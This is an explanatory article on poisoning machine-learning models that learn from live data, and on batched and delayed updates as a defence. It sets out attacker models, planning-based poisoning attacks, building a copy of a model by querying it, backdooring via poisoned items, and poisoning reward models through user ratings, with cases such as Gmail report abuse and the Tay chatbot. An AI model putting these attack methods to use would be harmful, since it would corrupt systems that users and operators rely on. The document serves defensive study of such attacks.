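# Batched and Delayed Model Updates as a Defence Against Online Data Poisoning, and Their Cost in Responsiveness

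## How a model that learns from live data can be poisoned

An online learner is a machine-learning model that keeps updating its parameters from data that arrives while it is in use. The standard example is a spam filter that adjusts itself whenever a user marks a message, and malware detectors and recommendation systems can work the same way. Such a model adapts to change without anyone having to rebuild it. But everyone who supplies data has a small influence on the model, and some of them act in bad faith. Poisoning is the practice of supplying or altering training data so that the model learns what the attacker wants.

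Batched and delayed updating is one defence. The operator collects items into batches, holds them for a time, screens them, and puts an updated model into service only at intervals, rather than letting the model learn from each item as it arrives. This makes the model less responsive, because it is trained on older data than it otherwise would be. How much the defence helps depends on how an unprotected learner responds to a hostile item.

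### The update rule

Much of the theory of poisoning studies a simple and widely used learner, online gradient descent. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2019), in *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning*, write its update as

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η ∇ℓ(θₜ, xₜ, yₜ)

Here θₜ denotes the model's current parameters and (xₜ, yₜ) the newly arrived item, an input and its label, such as an email and "spam". The loss ℓ measures how badly the current model does on that item. Its gradient ∇ℓ points in the direction that increases the loss fastest, so the learner steps the opposite way. The learning rate η scales the step.

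A simple example is a model that consists of one number, an estimate of an average. The estimate is 10, the learning rate η is 0.1, and an item with the value 20 arrives. With half the squared distance as the loss, the gradient is 10 − 20 = −10, and the new estimate is 10 − 0.1 × (−10) = 11. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) uses the same example and writes the new estimate as (1 − η) times the old one plus η times the new item. Each item therefore moves the estimate a tenth of the way towards its own value. If the true average is 10 and an attacker sends the value 20 seven times in a row, the estimate rises from 10 to above 15. The attacker doesn't have to break into the system to do this, only to submit data that the model learns from as designed.

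An attacker can poison a model through the inputs, the labels or both. MITRE's *Poison Training Data*, an entry in a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, covers both methods. Poisoning differs from evasion, in which the attacker leaves the model alone and disguises a single message so that the filter misjudges it. Successful poisoning moves the filter's decision boundary, which affects how it classifies every message that follows.

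### What the attacker knows and wants

Wang and Chaudhuri (2018), in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, distinguish two kinds of attacker by their aim. A semi-online attacker cares only about the final model, as when a company trains on a stream and then deploys the result. A fully-online attacker wants the model to perform badly throughout the stream, as a saboteur of a stock-price predictor might. In this first formulation, both attackers know the entire stream in advance and can alter at most K items.

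A year later Wang and colleagues redefined the two attackers so that they also differ in what they know. The semi-online attacker still sees the whole stream and can insert up to K items anywhere in it. The fully-online attacker sees only the past, can insert items only at positions fixed beforehand, and tries to maximise the sum of the model's losses on the honest items over the whole period. The fully-online attacker is closer to a hostile user of a live service, who cannot see future data or choose when every item arrives. The semi-online attacker is mainly useful to theorists, because a defence that holds against someone who knows the future will also hold against weaker attackers. Both attackers know the learning algorithm and any filter in use.

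The attacker's aim affects where in the stream the poison goes. Wang and Chaudhuri attacked linear classifiers that learned from streams of 400 items, drawn from synthetic data, two image collections and a spam dataset. When the learning rate stayed constant or fell slowly, attacks on the final model concentrated on the end of the stream, where too few clean items remained to undo the damage. Attacks on performance throughout the stream mostly favoured the beginning, since an early error reduces accuracy for longer. The first result is relevant to models trained on a schedule, because the hours before a training run closes are the end of a stream.

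Attackers also differ in whether they react to the model. A static attacker corrupts part of the data once, before training starts, while an adaptive attacker observes how the model changes and chooses the next poisoned item accordingly. Bose and colleagues, who call the adaptive attacker dynamic, assume that each arriving item is poisoned with a fixed small probability ε, and that the attacker picks the poisoned item's value after seeing the model's entire history up to that moment. They concede that this much knowledge may look unrealistic, but they keep the assumption because they want worst-case guarantees and because outsiders can sometimes reconstruct a model's hidden parameters by querying it. *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2026) also assumes that the attacker knows the model's current state.

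Reacting to the model's behaviour matters most to an attacker who cannot foresee the data. An attacker with the complete data stream and the learner's code can compute every future state of the model without observing it, because plain gradient descent gives the same result each time on the same data. A real attacker has neither, so they have to send some data, see what the live model does, and adjust. Slowing the release of new models interferes with that loop.

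### Two attacks on live services

The clearest public case of deliberate poisoning concerns Gmail. In *Attacks against machine learning* (May 2018), Elie Bursztein of Google described at least four large-scale attempts to skew Gmail's spam classifier between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. Groups of spammers reported massive amounts of spam as not spam. In terms of the update rule, they left the input x unchanged and falsified the label y, hoping to shift the boundary between good mail and spam in their favour.

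Bursztein does not say whether any of the four attempts worked or how often Google retrained the filter. The case is therefore good evidence that organised groups attack feedback channels, but it does not show how quickly they can degrade a live filter. His advice to other builders includes limiting how many examples any one user can contribute and requiring a new classifier to pass tests before launch.

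A limit per user helps less when the attacker controls many accounts. *Spam or ham* (Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2011) studied the same trick at a large web mail provider, using four months of voting data. Spammers there ran bots that controlled compromised accounts and voted "not spam" on incoming spam. The paper's detection method flagged 1.1 million potentially compromised accounts, with a false positive rate of 0.17%. The false votes let spammers use their sending addresses for longer before the provider cut them off. This is a problem for a defence built on delay, because delaying updates also slows the filter's learning from true spam reports.

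The better-known case is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and withdrew within a day, after it had posted racist and sexist messages. By then it had sent more than 96,000 tweets, according to MIT Technology Review's *Why Microsoft Accidentally Unleashed a Neo-Nazi Sexbot* (2016). The public evidence does not quite establish that Tay was a poisoned online learner, though people often cite it as the standard example of one.

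Some of Tay's worst output involved no learning. A user who told it "repeat after me" got back whatever words came next, as Walker (2016) reported in *Reason* the next day. It is not publicly known whether a programmer wrote that behaviour in by hand, though the blog Exploring Possibility Space (2016) guessed so at the time, without inside knowledge. Other offensive replies came without the command, so the echo does not explain all of them. Microsoft called Tay "a machine learning project" in a statement that Ingram (2016) quoted in *Fortune*, and added that some responses were inappropriate "as it learns". One of Tay's developers had told BuzzFeed on launch day that "the more you talk to her the smarter she gets".

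MITRE's catalogue entry goes further, stating that Tay used conversations with Twitter users as training data, that attackers used the "repeat after me" command to skew that data, and that Tay later produced the same language to other users unprompted. If that is right, Tay was an online learner with no hold, no effective screening and a very short update interval. But Microsoft's remarks fit more than one design, because a bot can get "smarter" with use either by changing its parameters after every exchange or by storing users' phrases and retrieving them later, with no change to its parameters. Tay is therefore weak evidence about gradient descent, although it does illustrate what happens when strangers' text can reach other users within hours.

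*AI Integrity* (2026), a report on backdoors and secret loyalties in AI systems, points out that attackers could gradually shift a language model's behaviour by coaxing undesirable answers from it and giving them thumbs-up ratings, if its developer trains on those ratings.

### Four settings and one data item

An operator who wants to slow down a model that learns from live data has four separate settings to choose. They are easy to confuse because a single decision, such as retraining every Sunday on the past week's data, can set several of them at once.

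- **Batch size** is the number of items that one update learns from together.
- **Update interval** is the time between one released version of the model and the next.
- **Hold** is the minimum age an item must reach before the model may learn from it.
- **Sanitisation** is the removal or down-weighting of suspect items before the model learns from them.

Suppose a service uses batches of 500, releases a model every Monday at 06:00, and holds each item for three days. A user's report arrives on a Tuesday morning.

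| Time | What happens to the item | What governs it |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 10:00 | It arrives and goes into storage; the live model does not change | |
| Until Friday 10:00 | It waits, while complaints and news of hacked accounts come in | Hold |
| Sunday 22:00 | The operator screens every item that is old enough | Sanitisation |
| Sunday 23:00 | A copy of the model learns from it together with 499 others | Batch size |
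| Monday 04:00 | The updated copy must pass a set of tests | Release check |
| Monday 06:00 | The updated copy replaces the live model | Update interval |

The report takes five days and 20 hours to reach the public. If it had arrived on the Friday at 10:00, it would have been only 60 hours old at Sunday's screening and would have waited for the following week's run, taking nine days and 20 hours in all. In general, if H is the hold, P the time from screening to release and U the update interval, an item takes between H + P and H + P + U to affect the live model, which here is between three days eight hours and ten days eight hours. The same two figures give the age of the newest data behind the live model on the morning of its release and just before its replacement. Batch size affects these figures only by changing how long training takes.

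Batching removes the attacker's control over the order of updates. Return to the estimate of 10 with a learning rate of 0.1, and suppose nine honest items of value 10 arrive along with one poisoned item of value 20. A learner that updates on each item ends at 11 if the poisoned item comes last, but at about 10.39 if it comes first, because the nine honest items then pull the estimate back. A learner that takes a single step on the average of all ten ends at 10.1 regardless of the order. Most of that improvement comes from slower learning, since taking one step per ten items also makes the learner much slower to follow honest data. If the operator raises the learning rate to about 0.65, so that ten honest items move the estimate as far as they did before, the batch learner ends at 10.65, which is the average of the item-by-item results over the ten possible positions of the poisoned item.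 The attacker can then no longer do better than that average by choosing the position. The attacker also cannot react to model changes within a batch, since every gradient is computed from the same starting model.

The update interval limits how often an attacker can see an updated model. An operator can train a private copy on each item as it arrives, with a batch size of one, and still release a model only once a week. An attacker who depends on watching the live model then sees only 52 updates a year, however many items they send. The interval does not by itself guarantee any time for inspection. With weekly releases and no holding period, poisoned data that arrives a minute before Sunday's screening is in the live model eight hours later.

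A hold closes that gap by giving every item a minimum age before it reaches the model, but it does not reduce the item's influence. If nobody uses the three days to learn about the data or the people who sent it, the poison has the same effect three days later. Sanitisation can keep a particular item out altogether, but only if a filter can distinguish it from legitimate data.

### Why a lower learning rate is something else

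Lowering η also slows the learner, so poisoning it takes more items. At a learning rate of 0.01, the hostile value of 20 moves the estimate from 10 only to 10.1, and an attacker needs 69 such items in a row to push it past 15, instead of seven. But the model needs just as many honest items to follow a real change of the same size. Lowering η also doesn't delay updates, so each poisoned item still takes effect at once, before anyone has looked at it, and the attacker can still observe the effect.

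A lower learning rate helps even less against patient attackers. Suppose that 5% of all items are poisoned, always with the value 20, while honest items average 10. The estimate then settles around 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 20 = 10.5. The learning rate doesn't change this value, only how long the estimate takes to reach it and how much it then fluctuates.

A learning rate that shrinks over time can make poisoning more damaging. Wang and Chaudhuri compared a constant rate with one that fell slowly, in proportion to 1/√t, and one that fell fast, in proportion to 1/t. Their attacks did the most damage to models using the fast-falling rate. They conjecture that such a model depends heavily on its first few items, so an attacker who poisons those causes an error that later data has too little influence to correct. The decaying rates started higher than the constant one, so the result is evidence against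 shrinking the rate during the stream but leaves a uniformly small rate largely untested.

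## What an attacker gains by reacting to each update

Releasing new models less often gives an attacker less feedback, so its value as a defence depends on how much that feedback helps the attacker. Most theoretical work assumes an attacker who sees every update, but a defender needs to know how much weaker the attacker becomes without seeing them all.

### Poisoning as a control problem

Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019), in *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, treat poisoning as a problem in control theory, the branch of engineering concerned with steering systems that change over time. A controller observes the state of a system, takes an action that affects the next state, and tries to keep the total cost low over the whole run. Here the system is the learner. Its state consists of the current parameters θₜ and the honest item zₜ that has just arrived. The attacker's action is to replace that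 item with a poisoned one, aₜ, from which the learner computes its next parameters:

θₜ₊₁ = f(θₜ, aₜ)

The function f is the learner's update rule, for example one step of gradient descent. At each step the attacker incurs a cost with two parts:

g = λ · g_nef(θₜ) + g_per(zₜ, aₜ)

The "nefarious" cost g_nef measures how far the model is from what the attacker wants. The perturbation cost g_per measures how heavily the attacker altered the item, and the weight λ sets the balance between the two. The choice of g_nef depends on the attacker's aim. An attacker with a particular model in mind uses the distance to that model, while a saboteur uses the negative of the distance from a good model. An attacker who wants to plant a backdoor, meaning misbehaviour that only special inputs trigger, uses the model's loss on those inputs. In each case the attacker minimises the expected sum of future costs,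 giving less weight to later ones.

When an attacker tries to minimise total effort over time, a large alteration now can be worthwhile if it moves the model to a state that small alterations can maintain.

Zhang and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the update rule, the initial model and every item so far, but not the future items or the distribution that produces them. In one of their two attack methods, the attacker estimates the distribution from past items, samples a plausible future from it, and computes the best series of poisoned items for the next h steps. The attacker sends only the first item and plans again when the next one arrives. The other method uses reinforcement learning to train a policy, a rule that turns any state into a poisoned item. The attacker trains the policy once on data from before the attack, then applies it without further planning.

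Zhang and colleagues also prove a limit on how much the attacker loses by not knowing the distribution. If the estimated and true distributions differ by at most δ in total, the extra cost is at most γ·C·δ/(1 − γ)², where C is the largest possible cost of one step and γ is the discount factor applied for each step into the future. For data drawn from a finite set, this limit shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the attacker sees n items. The guarantee is weak in practice because, with the γ of 0.99 used in the experiments, the limit is 9,900·C·δ, while the total cost can never exceed 100·C. The limit is therefore informative only when δ is below about 0.01, and the experiments are better evidence.

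### What planning ahead is worth

In the simplest experiment, the learner tries to find the centres of two clusters of numbers, which truly lie at −1 and +1. It starts from −2 and +2, and the attacker wants to push its estimates outwards to −3 and +3, against the direction of learning. Over 500 items, the attackers incurred these total costs:

| Attacker | Sees the current model | Plans ahead | Knows future items | Total cost |
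|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | | | | 3,643 |
| Greedy | Yes | No | No | 3,372 |
| Learned policy | Yes | Through training | No | 1,267 |
| Repeated planning | Yes | 100 steps | No | 1,265 |
| Clairvoyant | Can compute it | Whole stream | Yes | 1,256 |

The greedy attacker, who minimises only the immediate cost, altered each item slightly and never moved the model far. The planning attackers made large alterations early, quickly drove the estimates towards the target, and then held them there at low cost. They came within 1% of the clairvoyant attacker, who knows the whole stream in advance.

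The pattern held on ten streams of real data, five for a classifier and five for a clustering model, each 300 items long. Greedy attacks did only slightly better than no attack on all ten. Repeated planning matched the clairvoyant attacker on the seven streams where it planned 80 steps ahead. On the other three, Zhang and colleagues cut the planning horizon to 20 steps so that each attack took at most 24 hours to compute, and the learned policy did better than repeated planning. For about the first 50 items on several of the classifier streams, the planning attackers' cumulative results were worse than with no attack, before their early effort began to help.

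These results mostly measure the benefit of planning, although they are often taken as proof that reacting makes an attacker powerful. The greedy attacker also sees the model's current state, so the drop from 3,372 to about 1,265 comes from planning. The clairvoyant attacker could write out the entire attack beforehand and never look at the model. None of the experiments includes an attacker who can plan but cannot see the model's current state, which is the kind that delayed release would produce.

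### The case for delay

The argument that a longer update interval weakens an attacker has three premises:

1. The attacker's advantage depends on knowing the model's current parameters.
2. Between releases, the live model reveals nothing new about the copy in training.
3. The attacker cannot work out the hidden parameters by simulating the learner.

If all three hold, an attacker facing weekly releases has to choose a week's worth of poisoned data based on an outdated model.

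Whether an attacker benefits from knowing the model's current state depends on the learner and the attacker's aim. In the earlier example, a running estimate of an average moves a tenth of the way towards each new item. An attacker who wants to raise the estimate should always send the highest value the system will accept, so seeing the current estimate does not help. An attacker who wants to hold it at exactly 15 needs to know whether it is above or below 15. Attackers have more reason to observe a classifier, because the effect of an item depends on the model's current state. In the linear classifiers that Bose and colleagues study, an item that the model already classifies correctly by a wide enough margin has no effect on the update. Poison designed for an earlier version of the model can therefore fail to influence the current one.

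A live model's fixed parameters cannot carry information about data that arrived after they were fixed. But a frozen model is easier to copy, because an attacker can keep querying the same parameters between releases, whereas answers from a constantly changing model soon go out of date. The service may also leak information in other ways, for example by suspending accounts whose submissions fail its screening. Each release still shows the combined effect of everything since the previous one, so the attacker can react from release to release. Theorists use policy regret to measure the harm from such reactions.

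Zhang and colleagues' attacker knows enough to compute the hidden parameters exactly, so the premise about simulation does not hold in this case. Hiding the model from this attacker gives no protection, however long the interval.

Real attackers rarely see what other people submit, and without that data their simulation drifts away from the true model. Suppose the honest items fed into the running estimate average 10 with a standard deviation of 2, and the attacker knows both figures but sees none of the items. After ten items, the attacker's forecast of the estimate has a typical error of 0.43. This error never exceeds 0.46, however long the operator waits, because old items lose weight in the estimate as fast as new ones add uncertainty. But if the honest average shifts from 10 to 12 without the attacker noticing, the forecast will eventually be off by a further 2. Secrecy therefore protects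 this learner mainly when the world changes in ways the attacker doesn't see, which is also when an outdated model serves its users worst.

### An attacker with an outdated copy

*An Adversarial Nested Bandit Approach for Neural Contextual Bandits* (Telikani and Gandomi, 2026) gives some direct evidence of what an attacker loses by working from stale knowledge. The paper tests attacks on systems that repeatedly choose among options and learn from the results, as a recommender does when it picks a restaurant or film to show. Researchers call such a system a contextual bandit, and the description of the options that it receives in each round is the context. The attacker could alter the contexts slightly and see which option the system chose, but could not see its parameters or the rewards it received. The attacker used the observed choices to build a copy of the system, then used the copy to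 design each alteration.

Because the real system kept learning, the attacker had to refit the copy regularly. Telikani and Gandomi varied how often this happened while the copy always learned from the latest 400 rounds. Over 5,000 rounds, 200 of which the attacker could alter, the system lost the following amounts of reward compared with always making the best choice:

| Data | Refit every 50 rounds | Every 100 rounds | Every 200 rounds |
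|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp (restaurant ratings) | 742 | 684 | 615 |
| MovieLens (film ratings) | 699 | 718 | 618 |
| Disin (real and fake news) | 543 | 558 | 484 |

Refitting every 200 rounds instead of every 100 reduced the damage by 10% to 14%. This supports the idea that outdated knowledge weakens an attack, but the effect is modest. Going from 100 rounds to 50 helped the attacker on only one of the three datasets. The figures are also noisy. In another test on Yelp, Telikani and Gandomi report damage of 673 ± 52, and elsewhere they report 393 for what appear to be the same settings.

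The experiment differs from delayed release in two other ways. First, the system kept learning after every round and only the attacker's copy was out of date, whereas an operator who delays releases also leaves users with an old model. Second, the alterations also misled the system while it was choosing, so part of the damage is evasion rather than poisoning.

Having any copy of the model mattered far more to an attacker than having an up-to-date one. On Yelp, random alterations made without a copy caused damage of only 134. An operator who releases a model every week and lets anyone query it gives attackers good material for building a copy, even if that copy is always somewhat old.

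### Why batch size can matter

*Attacks on Online Learners* (Margiotta, Goldt and Sanguinetti, 2023) includes an attacker that never reacts to anything, a comparison missing from the earlier experiments. All the attackers in the paper falsify only the labels. The constant attacker falsifies them to the same degree throughout, while the greedy attacker adapts to the current data and model but considers only the effect on the next step. In simulations with linear models and simple neural networks, the constant attacker always did worst. The greedy attacker did almost as well as a clairvoyant one wherever the researchers could compute the clairvoyant attack.

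Greedy attacks succeeded here but failed for Zhang and colleagues. The main difference is how much weight the attacker gives to the next step. Margiotta and colleagues multiply the harm at that step by a factor that reflects how long a change to the model lasts, which is 50 in their linear simulations. A well-chosen factor gives the attacker much of the benefit of planning ahead. This is bad for defenders because a near-optimal attack then needs little computing power.

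Their main theoretical result concerns batch size. The learner is linear, its inputs follow a normal distribution, and it takes one gradient step per batch of P items. For every batch the attacker picks a number a and shifts all the labels by that fraction of the way from their honest values to the attacker's preferred ones. A parameter C sets the cost of doing so. The variable d measures where the learner ends up, from 0 for the honest model to 1 for the attacker's target. For a greedy attacker, the average model settles at

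d = 1 / ( (P/(P + 2)) · C + 1 )

Larger batches keep the model closer to the truth:

| Batch size | d when C = 1 | d when C = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.38 |
| Very large | 0.50 | 0.33 |

When the attacker wants the model to give the opposite of every correct answer, a linear model still classifies everything correctly if d is below the halfway point of 0.5, but gets everything wrong if d is above it. With very large batches, accuracy therefore drops from 100% to zero as C falls below 1. At C = 2, increasing the batch size from one to ten is enough to bring the average model's d back below 0.5.

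The effect arises because falsifying some labels moves the model further than falsifying others. The gradient is large for items on which the honest and target models disagree strongly. An attacker who handles one item at a time can falsify those labels heavily and mostly leave the rest alone. In a large batch with one shared value of a, the attacker cannot target those items separately, and their effect is averaged with that of weaker items. At C = 1, an attacker facing single items pushes the model to 0.75 with an average a of 0.25, whereas one facing very large batches reaches only 0.50 and needs an a of 0.50.

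An attacker who always uses the same a brings a linear learner to d = a. The value that best balances harm against cost is a = 1/(C + 1), which is 0.50 at C = 1 for every batch size. With very large batches, the greedy attacker therefore does no better than one who never looks at the data or the model. This is because the attacker can no longer tailor falsifications to individual items, even though the model's parameters remain fully visible. The result therefore supports batching but has little bearing on the case for infrequent releases.

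It also depends on the attacker having to treat every item in a batch alike. If the attacker can choose a separate a for each item, Margiotta and colleagues show that the model settles at

d = 1 / (C/3 + 1)

The formula no longer depends on batch size. At C = 1, d is 0.75 for batches of one, ten or ten thousand. On most live services, separately chosen perturbations are more realistic than a shared one. A spammer who reports messages as "not spam" decides on each report separately, even if the operator later processes 500 reports together. A shared perturbation fits an attacker who intercepts data in bulk and has no time to examine it.

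Honest data offers more dependable protection. If the attacker can reach only a fraction ρ of each batch, and applies the same a to all the items within reach, the formula becomes

d = 1 / ( (P/(ρP + 2)) · C + 1 )

With C = 1 and a tenth of the data under attack, d is 0.23 for batches of ten and 0.11 for batches of 100. For very large batches it approaches 1/(C/ρ + 1), or 0.09, as though the attacker's penalty for each falsification had become ten times as large. The formula assumes that the attacker doesn't know how much clean data the learner also uses and so doesn't compensate for it; an attacker who did know would falsify the data more heavily.

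The main findings carried over to real images. Margiotta and colleagues trained two models, logistic regression (a simple linear classifier) and LeNet (a small neural network), to tell handwritten ones from sevens in the MNIST images. They also took two larger networks, VGG11 and ResNet18, that others had trained on a broad image collection, and retrained only the last layer of each to distinguish cats from dogs in CIFAR10, a set of small photographs. Greedy attacks made accuracy collapse suddenly in all four models once falsifying data became easy enough, and smaller batches made every model easier to steer. The agreement with the theory is qualitative, and the LeNet results come from single runs. None of the models had a defence, and the character of the honest data never changed.

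### A ceiling on the harm from any reacting attacker

Experiments with particular attacks cannot rule out a better one. Bose and colleagues therefore compute a certificate, an upper bound on the harm that any adaptive attacker can cause. Like Zhang and colleagues, they describe the attack as a Markov decision process, a model of step-by-step decisions in which the next state depends only on the present state and the action taken. The state is the model's parameters θ, and the action is the poisoned item z, which must come from an allowed set, such as values that pass an outlier filter. As before, only a small random fraction ε of the items are poisoned. The attacker wants to maximise the long-run average of some measure of harm, ℓ(θ).

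Finding the best attack directly would mean searching through every possible rule for choosing z. Bose and colleagues avoid this with a technique from optimisation called duality, which replaces a hard search for a maximum with an easier search for an upper bound. Take any function V that assigns a number to each possible θ, and write θ′ for the parameters after the next update. The long-run average harm can then never exceed

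the maximum, over all θ and all allowed z, of ℓ(θ) + E[V(θ′)] − V(θ)

where E denotes the expected value. The reasoning is short. Over a long run the rises and falls of V cancel out, so the terms involving V add nothing to the average. The average harm therefore equals the average of the whole expression, and an average cannot exceed a maximum. Every choice of V gives a valid ceiling, but some ceilings are too high to be useful. Bose and colleagues use quadratic functions, for which standard software can find the lowest ceiling in the case of mean estimation.

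Suppose that, for the running estimate, honest items always have the value 10, the learning rate is 0.1, 5% of items are poisoned, and the attacker may send any value from 0 to 20. If harm is the squared error of the estimate, the certificate V(θ) = 7.5 × (θ − 10)² gives a ceiling of 0.64 on average harm. An attacker who sends 20 every time, without looking at the model, causes average harm of 0.50. Reacting to the estimate can therefore add at most 0.14, so hiding the estimate would help little. For other learners, an operator could compare a certificate with the damage from a blind attack in the same way to decide whether secrecy is worth pursuing.

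Bose and colleagues also use certificates to design defences. They choose the learner's settings to minimise a weighted sum of its ordinary loss and its certified worst case, averaged over a range of possible data distributions. For mean estimation in 20 dimensions, they used ten randomly chosen distributions to tune the random noise that the learner adds to each update. On 50 other distributions, they report much lower error under attack than with no defence. This gain is puzzling because independent noise should not be able to lower the worst case. An attacker could send exactly the same poisoned items as before, and the noise would then only add to the squared error.

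The classification experiments provide stronger evidence. Bose and colleagues tuned the learning rate and the strength of regularisation, a penalty that keeps the parameters small, on some pairs of image classes. They then tested these settings on a different pair, with between 1% and 5% of the data poisoned. On MNIST, CIFAR10 and FashionMNIST, a collection of clothing images, the loss stayed below the certificate under every attack they tried. The attacks flipped labels or adjusted a poisoned item to increase the model's loss. None involved planning ahead, which Zhang and colleagues found to make a large difference, so the experiments test the certificate only lightly.

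A last experiment used HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings of language-model responses, to train a reward model. Reward models predict how highly people will rate a response, and developers use them to train language models. Badly chosen settings left the reward model open to adaptive attacks, and the certificates correctly identified those settings as risky. ServiceNow's *Certifying robustness against dynamic data poisoning*, a summary from the company where one of the researchers works, goes somewhat beyond the evidence when it presents the framework as a way to protect reward models and fraud detectors. The reward model tested was a linear function of 30 features extracted by an existing language model, and the image classifiers were just as small. Bose and colleagues leave deep learning to future work.

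For an operator considering slower updates, the larger gap is that the certified learners update after every item. The general theorem could in principle cover a learner that updates in batches, but the operator would need a new calculation to find its bound. Because the certificate assumes that the attacker sees everything, it gives the same bound whether the operator releases a model every minute or every month. It also limits the average harm over time, whereas an attacker who faces weekly releases cares about the state of the model at the moment of release.

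*Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* comes closer to batched updating, since its learner works through a series of whole datasets. The attacker again knows the current model, but has a limited budget for each dataset and can use it to shift the data's average or make the data noisier. The paper calls an attack infrequent if the number of poisoned datasets stays fixed however long learning continues, and frequent if that number grows in proportion to the total. Its proposed defence, a verification step between datasets, provably converges as long as the number of poisoned datasets grows more slowly than the total. The guarantee therefore depends on how often the attacker poisons a dataset rather than on what they can see, and it doesn't cover a spammer who contributes to every weekly batch.

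## What fixed-length batches guarantee against a reacting opponent

The certificates in the previous section cover learners that update after every item. Separate theoretical work studies a learner that changes its behaviour only at intervals while an opponent reacts to what it does. Its main results support the defence's update interval but don't cover holds or sanitisation.

The learner and an opponent play a game of T rounds. In each round, the learner picks an action and incurs a loss between 0 and 1, which the opponent determines. For a mail provider, the action might be which of several spam filters to run, and the loss might be the share of messages that the filter gets wrong. In the bandit version of the game, the learner sees the loss of the action it took but not the losses it would have incurred from the others.

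### Regret and policy regret

Regret is the learner's total loss minus the total loss of the best single action, played in every round. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, argue that the usual way of calculating it stops making sense once the opponent reacts. Write Xₜ for the learner's action in round t and fₜ for the loss in that round, which may depend on every action so far. The ordinary regret against a fixed action y is the expected value of

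Σ fₜ(X₁, …, Xₜ) − Σ fₜ(X₁, …, Xₜ₋₁, y)

and the policy regret is the expected value of

Σ fₜ(X₁, …, Xₜ) − Σ fₜ(y, …, y)

where y is whichever action makes the difference largest. In the ordinary version, the opponent reacts to what the learner really did, while the learner somehow plays y in secret. In the policy version, the learner plays y from the start and the opponent reacts to that. If the opponent never reacts, the two are equal.

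Suppose a provider can run filter A or filter B. Filter A sends an error message for each email it blocks, and spammers use these messages to write spam that beats both filters the next day. Filter B reveals nothing, so the spam stays easy to catch. A provider that runs A for T days loses 1 on every day after the first. Its ordinary regret is close to zero, because B would have done just as badly against the spam that A helped to create. Its policy regret is about T, because B would have lost nothing if it had run from the start. As Arora and colleagues point out, an algorithm can achieve low ordinary regret by making the alternatives look bad.

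### An opponent who never forgets

Policy regret is a fairer measure, but no learner can keep it low against every opponent. Any learner plays some action y in the first round with a probability p above zero. Suppose the opponent assigns every action a loss of 0 in the first round. In every later round, it assigns every action a loss of 1 if the learner's first action was y, and 0 otherwise. The learner's expected loss over T rounds is then about pT, while a learner that always played some other action would have lost nothing. Policy regret therefore grows in proportion to T. Ordinary regret is zero, since every action has the same loss in any given round.

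If the provider in the example chooses its first filter by tossing a coin, this opponent causes it a loss of about 500,000 over a million rounds. Batching can't help, because the loss depends on a choice that the provider made before it had any information and can never reverse.

A useful guarantee therefore needs some limit on the opponent. Arora and colleagues limit the opponent's memory, so the loss may depend only on the current action and the m actions before it. *Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (2026) allows unlimited memory but limits the total size of the opponent's reactions to roughly √T.

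### How the batching construction works

Arora and colleagues start from any bandit algorithm with a known limit on its ordinary regret, R(J) after J rounds, that holds against reacting opponents. They then run it in batches of τ rounds:

1. At the start of a batch, the algorithm picks one action.
2. The learner plays that action for all τ rounds, and the algorithm receives no feedback in the meantime.
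3. At the end, the learner averages the τ losses and gives the algorithm that single number. The algorithm updates once and picks the next action.

The batch size and the update interval are both τ rounds, and the learner plays the same action throughout a batch. After m rounds, that action is all the opponent remembers, so the losses are exactly what they would be if the learner had always played it. If τ is much larger than m, the average loss over the batch is a good estimate of the action's loss once the opponent has adjusted to it.

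For any τ larger than m, the policy regret is at most

τ·R(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ

Take an algorithm with R(J) = √J, a million rounds, and an opponent who remembers one earlier action. With batches of 100, the bound has these parts:

| Term | Where it comes from | Value |
|---|---|---|
| τ·R(T/τ) | The algorithm plays T/τ long rounds, and each mistake lasts τ real rounds | 10,000 |
| Tm/τ | In the first m rounds of each batch, the opponent still reacts to the previous action | 10,000 |
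| τ | Rounds left over after the last full batch | 100 |
| Total | | 20,100 |

Without batches, the same algorithm has an ordinary regret of at most √1,000,000, or 1,000. That is 0.1% of the largest possible loss, compared with 2% for the guarantee with batches.

Longer batches increase the first term and reduce the second. The best length for this opponent is about 159 rounds, which lowers the total only to about 19,100. Against an opponent who remembers ten actions, longer batches of τ = 737 rounds give a bound of about 41,500, compared with 110,100 for batches of 100. A tenfold increase in memory therefore a little more than doubles the bound, provided that the operator knows m and sets the batch length accordingly.

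Real algorithms do somewhat worse than √J. For EXP3, a standard bandit algorithm, Arora and colleagues use the limit √(7Jk log k), where k is the number of actions. With two actions this is about 3.1 times √J, which raises the total for batches of 100 and a memory of one to about 41,000.

### The price of updating less often

The figures 1,000 and 20,100 measure different kinds of regret, so slower updates explain only part of the gap between them. *Adversarially Batched Online Learning* (Qiao and Wu, 2026) makes it possible to separate the parts. It studies learners that may update only at times someone else has chosen, against losses that an opponent fixes in advance. The best achievable regret in this setting, apart from constants and logarithmic factors, is the square root of the sum of the squared batch lengths. For equal batches this is √(Tτ), or 10,000 in the example. About half of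 the 20,100 therefore comes from updating only every 100 rounds, and a learner would face regret of that order even if nobody reacted to it. The other half allows for the opponent's memory.

This price depends on the number of updates and hardly at all on traffic. With J equal batches, √(Tτ) equals T/√J, which is an average of 1/√J per round:

| Updates | Number per year | Extra loss per round |
|---|---|---|
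| Hourly | 8,760 | 0.01 |
| Daily | 365 | 0.05 |
| Weekly | 52 | 0.14 |
| Monthly | 12 | 0.29 |

A loss of 0.14 per round is large for a filter whose worst possible loss is 1. More data doesn't reduce it, because the learner can still update its model only 52 times.

Irregular schedules do worse. If the operator of the million-round service updates every 100 rounds but once freezes the model for 100,000 rounds, the figure rises from 10,000 to about 100,000, nearly all of it due to that one freeze.

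These are worst cases, in which losses may change arbitrarily. Qiao and Wu find that batches do far less harm when each action has a fixed average reward. As long as no batch is much longer than all the earlier ones together, the learner does about as well as one that updates every round, apart from logarithmic factors. An operator whose environment is stable can therefore let the update interval grow as data accumulates. Weekly updates hurt performance mainly when the environment changes, as discussed in "What waiting costs when the world changes".

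### Why no cleverer learner avoids the cost

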